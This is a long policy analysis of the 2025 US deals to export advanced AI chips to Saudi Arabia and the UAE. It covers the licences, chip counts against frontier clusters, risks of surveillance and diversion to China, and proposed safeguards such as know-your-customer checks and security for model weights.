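# The debate over sending advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the Gulf after the May 2025 deals

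## What was agreed in May 2025 and which export rules applied

In May 2025 President Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). During the trip, American companies and officials announced plans to supply Saudi Arabia and the UAE with very large numbers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Analysts of AI governance and safety disagreed sharply about the plans. Critics feared that development of the most capable AI systems would move to autocracies, or that China could use the deals to get around American export controls. Supporters expected the sales to tie the Gulf's AI industry to American technology. Exporting the chips to the Gulf required the US government's permission.

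### Why governments control chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training a model means passing enormous amounts of data through it until its weights, the numbers that make up the model, reach useful values. Running the finished model for users takes additional compute. Developers do both on specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres.

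A developer also needs data and algorithms, but governments find both much harder to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can copy a dataset, algorithm or trained model without depriving the original holder of it. A chip is a physical object, so a government can keep it from a buyer. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in one cluster and a lot of electricity. Officials can count chips and calculate how much work they will do. A few firms also dominate several steps of production, including chip design, fabrication and the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

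The same paper lists weaknesses in the approach. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with less, and some dangerous specialised models need little compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or to help build a supply chain outside the controlling government's control. These two incentives matter most for the Gulf, where the buyers have money, ambition and close trade ties with China.

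### The licence requirement and the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to other countries, including the UAE, out of concern that China could get the chips through intermediaries, as Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) report in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*. From then on a seller needed an export licence, permission from the US Commerce Department to ship a controlled item to a named buyer, often with conditions. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces these rules.

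How strictly BIS treats a destination depends on its Country Group, a classification in US export law. The UAE was in group D:4, which covers missile-technology concerns, until July 2026, when BIS gave it a more favourable status, according to the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). China is in D:5, the group for countries under a US arms embargo. Sales to Saudi buyers also needed licences, as the department's later approval for a Saudi company confirms. The earlier position was strictly a licence requirement, although Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* calls it a ban on chip exports to the Middle East. Washington's bargaining power came from its ability to grant or refuse those licences.

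The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have added further export controls, with compliance due to begin on 15 May. It included a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The weight controls covered only certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and the rule also offered exceptions and a standing authorisation for vetted data centres.

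The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, would have bought chips almost freely, while most other countries faced caps that could rise if providers met security standards and reporting duties, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the restricted countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the rule aimed to avoid moving critical technology offshore while keeping the world's AI on "American rails". Nvidia and Microsoft fought the rule, while the AI developer Anthropic backed it.

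On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in a second tier. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, told enforcement officials to ignore the rule, and the bureau promised to formally repeal and replace it.

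None of this released any chips to the Gulf. BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement for most destinations but kept enforcing it for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This spared companies a new requirement when shipping outside those groups, but the older requirement still applied to shipments to Abu Dhabi. That week BIS also issued guidance on diversion, the illicit movement of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one, and on the use of American chips to train Chinese models. A Commerce official told the news site Axios that the guidance in effect made any deal subject to the department's approval (*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*).

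The legal status of the withdrawal remained unclear for eighteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the blanket order not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. Pillsbury, a law firm, took this to mean that the Diffusion Rule remained in legal effect. That July Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about the use of chips over a network by customers who never possess them. It also confirmed that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The same measure restored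 the earlier licence requirements for the three D groups, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. The legal doubt mattered little for the deals of May 2025, because a seller to either Gulf state needed a licence whether or not the Diffusion Rule was in effect.

### The Saudi announcements

The Saudi figures from May 2025 come from companies, and the buyer in every deal they cover was Humain, which was then days old. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs Humain, launched it in the week of Trump's visit, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia To Ship Over 18,000 AI Chips To Saudi Arabia*. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, whose business includes data centres, cloud services and AI models in Arabic.

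Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced the first order on 13 May at the Saudi-US Investment Forum in Riyadh, as Fortune (2025) reported. Humain would receive 18,000 GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's then-newest Blackwell generation, for a single supercomputer. In a joint announcement, NVIDIA (2025) and Humain described the supercomputer as the first phase of a plan for data centres with a projected capacity of up to 500 megawatts, filled with "several hundred thousand" chips over five years. Data-centre plans commonly give size in electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run.

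On the same day, AMD (2025), Nvidia's closest rival, announced an agreement with Humain to invest up to $10 billion in another 500 megawatts over five years. Some of this capacity may be in the United States, since AMD described a network of computing centres "stretching from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States". Commentators often add the Nvidia and AMD plans together and credit Saudi Arabia with a gigawatt, which may therefore be too high. Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI zone" in the kingdom, and the chip designer Qualcomm signed a memorandum of understanding.

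These were statements of intent by companies that stood to profit from the sales. The only defined first delivery was the 18,000 chips. Both chipmakers included the usual legal warning that results could differ from plans, and AMD listed export regulations and licensing requirements among the possible causes. Some of the plans advanced. In 2026 AMD reported that its first systems in Saudi Arabia were running, and by then it was aiming for a gigawatt by 2030 through a joint venture with Humain and the network-equipment maker Cisco.

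### The UAE campus

The United States did reach an agreement with the UAE government, though it had few details. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* announced a "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". The United States would support a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster, provided it met American security standards. The two governments would also make Emirati investment in the United States easier and set up a working group within 30 days. The announcement does not specify a number of chips.

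A second release, the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described the site. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, would build the ten-square-mile campus and run it with several American partners, using nuclear, solar and gas power. Approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, would have access to the compute. The governments promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks, which require a seller of computing time to establish who its customers are and who owns them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centres, a stronger claim than the release's description of G42 operating the campus "in partnership with" them. Who controls the chips day to day depends on which description is accurate.

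The best-known figure, 500,000 chips a year, comes from the press. Hawkins and colleagues at Bloomberg, and Reuters in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), cited unnamed people with knowledge of the talks. According to both, the UAE could import that many of the most advanced chips each year until at least 2027, with 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American companies building in the country. Reuters added that the arrangement might last until 2030, and that G42 would have to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. Both agencies warned that the terms could still change, and a later working group was to decide what counted as an advanced chip.

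The chip model affects the totals a good deal, because one chip may do several times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert different models into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the generation before Blackwell) that would do the same work. Bloomberg's sources put G42's share over the life of the deal at 1 million to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. If that covers three years at 100,000 chips a year, each chip counts as between three and five H100s.

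G42 is a politically connected buyer. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and its shareholders include the ruling family, the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. G42's partners in Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, were Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Just Security pointed out soon afterwards that nobody had disclosed how the American companies would divide their four fifths, whether G42 might own the entire cluster and rent space to them, or what Washington could do if someone broke the terms.

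### The licences of November 2025

The Commerce Department first authorised exports to the two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, on 19 November 2025, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States. Accounts of how many chips it approved differ by a factor of two. In the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, "both companies" receive approval to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 in total. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) seems to support the lower total.

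The higher figure, a combined limit of 70,000 GB300-equivalents for G42 and Humain, is almost certainly right. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, cited an emailed statement from the Commerce Department and gave the limit as 35,000 "each". The next day, Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) also attributed to the department a limit of 35,000 GB300-equivalents per company. Because the limit is on equivalents, a company that chose weaker chips could buy more of them.

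Humain was approved for almost twice as many chips as it had ordered in its first Nvidia deal. G42 was approved for about a third of the annual allowance the press had reported. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called the approvals modest compared with the roughly 500,000 chips that fill one gigawatt of capacity. The table applies that rate to the other figures but omits AMD's plan, which uses different chips.

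| Plan or approval | Stated size | Rough conversion | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first Nvidia order | 18,000 chips | 36 megawatts | NVIDIA and Humain |
| Humain's five-year plan with Nvidia | up to 500 megawatts | 250,000 chips | NVIDIA and Humain |
| UAE campus, first phase | 1 gigawatt | 500,000 chips | Commerce Department |
| UAE campus, complete | 5 gigawatts | 2.5 million chips | Commerce Department |
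| UAE imports, all buyers | 500,000 chips a year | 1 gigawatt a year | Unnamed sources in Malay Mail |
| Licence for G42 or Humain, each | up to 35,000 chips | 70 megawatts | Pietsch, citing the department |

The licences depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was still discussing with the companies when the department announced the licences. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish the requirements and set a timetable for delivery, because newer chips soon overtake advanced ones. The department also linked the approvals to agreements with both governments. The Saudi agreement was the US-Saudi Strategic AI Partnership, concluded in the same month as the approvals, which gave the kingdom the kind of government-level AI agreement that the UAE had obtained in May. The department's statement did not give any chip numbers for the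 partnership.

Much of the debate over these terms took place among American research institutes: the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Brookings Institution and the Institute for Progress. The White House made its case most visibly through David Sacks, its AI adviser, who had spent several days in the UAE before Trump arrived.

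## Whether the chips would move frontier AI development to autocracies

Frontier AI models are the most capable of their time, and developers train them on the largest clusters of chips they can assemble. Analysts compared the number of chips offered to the Gulf with the size of the largest clusters elsewhere to judge whether the region could host frontier development. They also asked who would own the chips and what an autocratic government might do with them.

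### How many chips it takes

Three days after the Riyadh forum, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), then fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed judging the deals by the number of chips exported in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*. If the main aim was to keep frontier development in the United States, they considered exports of tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk. They wrote that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents over two years would put Gulf companies on course to build frontier-scale data centres. More than a million by 2027 could be enough for the world's largest training cluster if one company held them all. The largest AI data centre at the time, built by Elon Musk's xAI, reportedly held about 200,000 H100s.

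The Diffusion Rule would have let a foreign company that met strict security standards buy 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027. The two authors expected that number to leave the company about a year behind the frontier, and their own 400,000 mark is only a quarter higher. The rule would also have let each trusted American company install up to 7 percent of its computing power in any one of a broad group of countries that included the Gulf states. Several hundred thousand chips could therefore have gone to the region even under Biden's policy, though several companies would have shared them.

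Applying the test requires converting chips into H100-equivalents. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count each GB200, a Blackwell chip, as about 2.5 H100s. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the same rate for the B200 and B300, which are also Blackwell chips. The table below assumes that every chip is a Blackwell chip worth 2.5 H100s. Its last column compares each total with Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee owned by xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and public records, put Colossus 2 at 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. Cottier and Bye, who work at Epoch AI, still ranked it as the world's largest in November.

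| Quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first order | 18,000 | 45,000 | 4% |
| Licence of November 2025, each company | 35,000 | 87,500 | 8% |
| Diffusion Rule cap, one vetted foreign company | varies | 320,000 | 29% |
| G42's reported allowance, two years | 200,000 | 500,000 | 45% |
| Humain's later hope | 600,000 | 1.5 million | 135% |
| UAE campus at its full 5 gigawatts | 2.5 million | 6.25 million | 560% |

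Humain's first order and the licences fall well inside the manageable range. G42's reported allowance would pass the 400,000 mark during its second year. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says G42 is set to receive vastly more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. That is true of the reported allowance, but the November 2025 licence covered little more than a quarter of the rule's cap. The licence is a weak guide to what G42 can buy now, because BIS gave the UAE a more favourable status in July 2026.

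At 2.5 H100s per chip, G42 would need four years to collect a million H100-equivalents, so Bloomberg's sources, who gave larger totals, were probably assuming that later chips would be more powerful. The unit of a limit therefore matters as much as its size, because a cap fixed in H100-equivalents tightens relative to the frontier each year, while an allowance of 100,000 of the newest chips provides more computing power with each generation.

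The largest AI computing sites have grown rapidly since the Carnegie test. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Colossus 2 has more than five times the computing power of the record holder of May 2025. The 400,000 mark was twice the size of the largest site in May 2025 and is now a little over a third of it. A million H100-equivalents was five times the largest site then and is slightly less than the largest now. Epoch AI projects that two American sites will have about 3.5 million or more around the end of 2027, so a company that reached a million by then would have less than a third of the leader's capacity. The largest site also passed the Diffusion Rule's cap of 320,000 between June and October 2025, so a buyer reaching the cap at the end of 2027 would be more than two years behind, rather than one.

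The UAE campus could still reach the frontier, because it is planned to hold far more chips than the first licences cover. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, noted that at full size it would hold more chips than any other AI project announced by May 2025. An unnamed administration official told The New York Times that the most powerful training facility of 2029 might be in the UAE. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no operating compute at the campus's first phase in late November 2026, but projected about 253,000 H100-equivalents in December and 2 million by early 2028. The 2028 figure would be nearly twice the compute of Colossus 2 today and more than half of what Epoch AI expects at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana by then.

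That projection depends on export permissions as well as construction. G42's reported allowance would total 300,000 chips over three years, and each chip would need the computing power of nearly seven H100s for the total to equal 2 million H100s. Otherwise, G42's American partners would have to supply many of the chips.

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes the Gulf's hope that the best Nvidia chips would let G42 or Humain train their own frontier models. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy doubted that chips would be enough, because many of the countries seeking them are short of skilled researchers. But they thought the Gulf's money and energy made it a plausible competitor at the scale under discussion.

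### Who owns and runs the chips

Half a million chips pose a different risk when divided among rival cloud companies than when held in one state company's data centre. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy preferred to divide sales among several competitors. If a few buyers received very large shipments, they wanted those buyers to be American subsidiaries or joint ventures between American companies, so that Washington could hold an American company responsible for misuse. They admitted that American cloud companies see little of what their customers do with the chips, and that it would still be unclear which country had the final say over AI systems in a Gulf data centre.

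The Saudi plans fit this advice poorly, since nearly everything announced in May 2025 ran through Humain, a state-owned company. The reported Emirati terms look better. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at CSIS, told The Cipher Brief that American hyperscalers would operate about 80 percent of the computing capacity going to the UAE. But Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips intended for Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. In that case, OpenAI would be renting them from a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser.

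Ownership matters most if a government decides to take control of the chips. It could order local companies to pool their chips to train one very large model, or seize chips that belong to foreigners. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought existing data centres would be difficult to nationalise and combine, so they expected divided ownership to reduce the danger. They still wanted a limit on the total, because divided ownership would not rule out pooling.

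Spreading chips across distant sites also makes them less useful to a government that seizes them, because training one model across several sites requires very fast connections. The UAE campus would offer little of this protection, because all five gigawatts would be on ten square miles. If the country imported the reported 500,000 chips a year and put them all there, the campus would gain 1.25 million H100-equivalents annually. A government that seized everything after one year would have more compute than Colossus 2 has today, and five times G42's own share.

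Washington's main deterrent against seizure is the threat to refuse further licences. The Carnegie paper estimates that AI chips last three to five years, so seized chips would soon lose their value. The threat should restrain rulers who want a steady supply for decades, but it would do less to restrain those who believed that one enormous training run could give them a decisive advantage. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, is reportedly a "true believer" in the near-term arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every task. The seizure scenario remains speculative, because those who raise it argue from what a government could do and have not pointed to any plan.

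A host government also has milder forms of pressure. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, pointed out that the Gulf states could cut the electricity at any time, whoever owned the chips. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, argued that Washington should at least have given the American hyperscalers an off-switch, and believed the UAE would have accepted one.

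### What Gulf rulers could do with the compute

One objection to sending the chips to Gulf autocracies is that rulers would use them to watch and control people at home. The UAE's two largest cities already have extensive surveillance systems. Abu Dhabi launched Falcon Eye, a network of thousands of cameras across the emirate, in 2016. Dubai's police launched Oyoon, which applies facial recognition to camera footage, in 2018.

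Adamson cited the two countries' history of surveillance and human rights abuses as a concern separate from any leak to China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) warned in the Foreign Policy essay *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* that large data centres could greatly strengthen both states' surveillance and cyber capabilities. They said that both states had a habit of spying on American citizens. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* raises the further concern that a government could start military programmes with chips it had obtained for civilian use.

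Falcon Eye and Oyoon show that Emirati authorities are willing to use surveillance tools. They are weaker evidence that the new chips would be decisive, because both systems were running years before the deals and recognising faces takes far less compute than training a frontier model. Larger clusters might let a government analyse speech, messages and video from a whole population, but it could start doing so with a small fraction of the chips under discussion.

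Caps at the level of the Carnegie test would therefore do little about repression. The Carnegie paper accepts that they would also do little about military uses. The American government runs nuclear-weapons simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer with 44,000 AMD chips, so even tens of thousands of chips would be enough for weapons modelling or sophisticated intelligence analysis. The paper considers it impractical to restrict sales at that level, because customers can already rent clusters of that size over a network. Conditions on how a buyer uses the chips would do more to address surveillance than a limit on how many it owns.

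### What democracies would give up

The international side of the objection depends on the number of chips. A government can inspect data centres on its own territory and regulate what their owners train there. If the largest clusters were in Abu Dhabi, American officials would need Emirati cooperation to do either. Janet Egan, a senior fellow at CNAS, told The Cipher Brief that new capabilities with serious security implications are most likely to appear in the world's largest data centres. On that view, the country that hosts them is likely to learn of a dangerous capability first and has the best chance of containing it.

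In the Foreign Policy essay, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy compared dependence on Gulf data centres to American dependence on Middle Eastern oil, which they thought had distorted foreign policy for half a century. They predicted that the new dependence could last as long. Anthropic had backed the Diffusion Rule and had similar objections to large training clusters in the Middle East. In a leaked message to staff in July 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that authoritarian governments could use control over AI's supply chain to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies. In the same message, he said Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, although he conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and still opposed putting the largest clusters there.

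Mowshowitz put the disagreement with the White House down to different ideas of winning. David Sacks, on his reading, counted it as an American victory when foreign companies bought American chips. Mowshowitz thought that what mattered was who used the chips, and above all who would first build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He did not regard Saudi Arabia or the UAE as reliable allies. Even so, he did not reject every possible agreement, and thought the deals justifiable under four conditions:

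- The United States keeps real control over the chips and over what they compute, holds the leverage, and can count on the Gulf states to stay friendly.
- Washington could not have obtained better terms.
- The deals greatly change how much compute America or China can bring into use, for instance because American companies would otherwise have lacked the money or electricity to run the chips.
- The partnerships are worth more diplomatically than they appear from public information.

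He required all four conditions, and the published terms did not establish any of them. He thought the administration's public arguments made matters worse, because Sacks treated the security problem as easy. But he allowed that unpublished terms might meet the conditions.

When asked whether democracy should be a precondition for AI deals, Egan answered that the countries concerned would never agree to this, and that Washington should look at where interests align and where they differ. Two months later, *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) proposed keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying partners elsewhere with "subfrontier" compute. Egan supported continued work with Saudi Arabia and the UAE on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute went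 further, arguing in *Foreign Policy* that if Washington judged the Gulf through a narrow frame of democracy against autocracy, it would turn away willing partners and leave an opening for China.

Egan's policy position is closer to that of the Carnegie critics than the rhetoric suggests. They also wanted a bargain, in which American companies would build some data centres with local partners such as G42 but keep their largest operations out of the Gulf, and Emirati companies would get enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. Both proposals are hard to apply because "subfrontier" has no fixed meaning. A gigawatt campus would have been far beyond the frontier in May 2025, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists an American site that already exceeds a gigawatt. Policymakers who adopted Egan's approach would need to set limits as a share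 of the leading American capacity, as the Diffusion Rule did with its 7 percent allowance, or revise them every year.

### Whether American power shortages justify building in the Gulf

Many supporters of the deals would have preferred to build data centres at home but doubted that the United States could do so fast enough. Egan warned in May 2025 that the American build-up was starting to stall because developers could not get electricity and permits quickly. Gulf governments do not face the same environmental and planning reviews, and can change their laws overnight. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose comments ChinaTalk reproduced, agreed that the United States might be a better place for the data centres, but expected local opposition to slow construction too much. He thought China might reach superintelligence first if the United States refused the deals. He leaned towards accepting them,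 with very little confidence in anyone's judgement, including his own. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted the Gulf's power supply, its money and closer technological ties among the main benefits of the deals.

The argument depends on what would otherwise have happened to the chips. If American companies could buy and power every advanced chip that Nvidia makes, each chip sent to the Gulf would leave one fewer in America. If some chips would sit idle for lack of electricity, America loses much less by exporting them. Mowshowitz leaned towards the first view, since the big technology companies seemed to have ample funds and chipmakers were producing as many top chips as they could. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy agreed that every major AI company was trying to buy every chip it could find. They blamed the power problem mostly on regulation, and suggested Australia, Canada, Finland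 and Norway as more reliable places to build if American projects remained stuck.

The full Abu Dhabi campus would draw about one percent of the electricity that the United States generates on average, which supports the claim that the shortage is largely a matter of policy. But the supporters were referring to the years a developer must wait for a connection at a particular site, and a large national supply does not shorten that wait.

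By late 2026 American developers had built faster than the warnings implied. Epoch AI estimated in November that the three largest AI data centres by operating power were all in the United States: New Carlisle in Indiana at about 1,037 megawatts, Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. The five largest sites by planned capacity were also American, with a combined 9.1 gigawatts due by 2028. Developers had to work around local obstacles. To power Colossus 2 quickly, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. The sites might have grown faster with more power, so these figures do not prove that electricity was plentiful, but they make it hard to argue that America needed the Gulf to stay at the frontier during these eighteen months.

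Critics also feared that the option of building in the Gulf would slow construction in the United States. A company that can build quickly in Abu Dhabi has less reason to fight for permits and power lines in Ohio, and politicians who face less pressure from industry have less reason to reform the rules. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy predicted a "race to the bottom" in which each developer would feel forced to use cheap Gulf energy and capital because its rivals did. They argued that the danger would remain even if the chips went only to American companies. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, told The New York Times that the United States still had the best engineers, companies and chips and should keep that advantage by speeding up permits and improving its grid. He feared that giant data centres in the Middle East could turn the Gulf states, or even China, into AI rivals.

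G42 was reportedly required to match its Emirati facilities with American ones, which partly addressed the concern that frontier AI development would move to autocracies. The American facilities would add to American capacity only if G42 brought money or electricity that American companies lack. If chips and grid connections are what limit capacity, G42's American projects would compete for them with everyone else's.

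## How chips or computing time could reach China, and the safeguards proposed

China is the largest trading partner of both Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and both Democrats and Republicans in Congress worried about leaks. Senate Democrats asked for guardrails to keep the technology from China and Russia. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, wanted "verifiable guardrails".

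American AI technology could reach China through the Gulf in three ways. Someone could divert the chips to China. A Chinese company could rent time on chips that stay in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, which is called remote access. A hacker or an employee could also copy the weights of an American model running in the Gulf, and China could then run the model on its own chips.

### Diversion of chips

David Sacks thought diversion would be easy to detect. The Cipher Brief reported that he favoured security agreements and a "trust-but-verify" approach. In June 2025 he complained publicly that people spoke of AI chips as if they could be smuggled in a briefcase. He said the newest ones come in two-ton server racks about eight feet tall, so an inspector can visit the data centre and count them.

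Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that inspections and other safeguards, perhaps including chips that report their location, could manage the risk of smuggling "pretty well". Georgia Adamson of CSIS worried more about what would happen if safeguards failed, because the United States is unlikely to recover exported chips any time soon. An inspection could reveal that chips were missing, but they might already be in use in China.

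Sacks's argument works better for a finished data centre with a known address than for chips that a middleman reroutes before anyone installs them. The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed International, a Singapore company under suspicion of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to Naharnet's *Trump administration to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to an executive who once led Megaspeed. That executive reportedly helped arrange $12 billion of chip deals between the two companies (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Nobody has proved the suspicion, but officials could probably have settled the matter by now if counting racks were as easy as Sacks suggested.

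Inspections show only where the chips are on the day of the visit, so Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed that buyers regularly report their chips' locations to the US government. They also wanted buyers to get American permission before passing chips to anyone else, and to cooperate with American investigations. Regular reports reveal careless record-keeping and give inspectors claims to check, though a dishonest buyer can file false ones.

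A location check built into the chip would rely less on the buyer's honesty. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within five milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometres of the server, because the signal travels both ways. A reply from Beijing, some 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 40 milliseconds. The method cannot find a chip that someone has unplugged, although a missing reply would be a reason to send an inspector. It also fails if a thief extracts the secret key and answers from another machine.

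A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing sales of some chips to China itself and capped shipments of each product at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. A Chinese company that can buy a chip legally has less reason to pay a smuggler for it, but would still want newer chips that the rule does not cover.

### Remote access

Egan considered remote access the more worrying route, because a company can use a huge data centre without owning any of it. Rented chips stay where they are, so they pass every inspection and location check.

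Renting computing power was also legal for years. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying it through the cloud fell outside its export regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). But a company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, according to BIS guidance described in Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. A Chinese company's Dubai office therefore needed permission to import even one advanced chip, but it could rent thousands in Abu Dhabi unless the owner's licence or contract forbade it. Megaspeed's known business was renting computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies.

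The main safeguard is the know-your-customer check, which Egan compared to the duties of banks. A bank must know enough about its customers to notice money laundering. In May 2025, she said, sellers of computing time had no comparable duty to look deeply into who was using it, even in the United States. A thorough check has several steps:

1. The seller establishes the customer's identity from registration papers and payment details. This catches a Chinese company that rents under its own name. It misses a shell company, which can have genuine papers and pay its bills on time.
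2. The seller traces the customer's ownership, through any holding companies, to the ultimate parent. Egan's example of why this matters was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. It made large numbers of chips that went to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, through a shell company whose story it had not examined closely. Even a full ownership check misses an independent company that secretly resells its computing time to a Chinese client.
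3. The seller measures how much computing power the customer uses across all its accounts. Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so it should stand out on the bill even if the seller never sees the customer's data. A customer can hide by dividing its work among several sellers.
4. The seller reports large or suspicious customers to a government, which can compare reports from different companies and find users who have divided their work. This depends on the seller reporting honestly and on officials having the time and intelligence to follow up.

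Egan warned that a check could look thorough and still fail, and that Washington would find it harder to ensure good checks once it had left them to another country. A Gulf company has a commercial reason not to look too closely at a customer who pays well, and an Emirati official may have diplomatic reasons not to offend China. Washington could punish American operators more easily, though they too would lose revenue by turning customers away.

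Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy proposed barring Chinese companies from using the exported chips remotely to train advanced models or for military or intelligence work, while leaving other services open to them. They saw an advantage in keeping Chinese customers dependent on foreign clouds, and feared that a complete ban would divide the internet further. To apply these limits, a seller would have to know what a customer was computing as well as who the customer was.

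### Theft of model weights and the secure data centre

A developer that serves a model from the Gulf has to store a copy of its weights there, where they could be stolen. OpenAI will face this risk if it uses the chips at Stargate UAE, as Epoch AI expects. With stolen weights, China would have an American model without paying to train it. Counting equipment would not reveal the theft, because the thief would take only a copy of the weights.

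RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks defences in five levels, according to the attackers they could probably keep out:

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

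The Carnegie proposal would require large data centres running advanced models to follow the National Security Agency's guidance on deploying AI securely and to match the protection that the federal government expects of contractors handling unclassified data. These measures would keep out many criminals, but a standard for unclassified data is unlikely to stop a Chinese intelligence agency pursuing the weights of a leading American model, the kind of attacker that defines levels 4 and 5. Securing a data centre in the Gulf is harder still because the host government controls the police, the power supply and staff visas.

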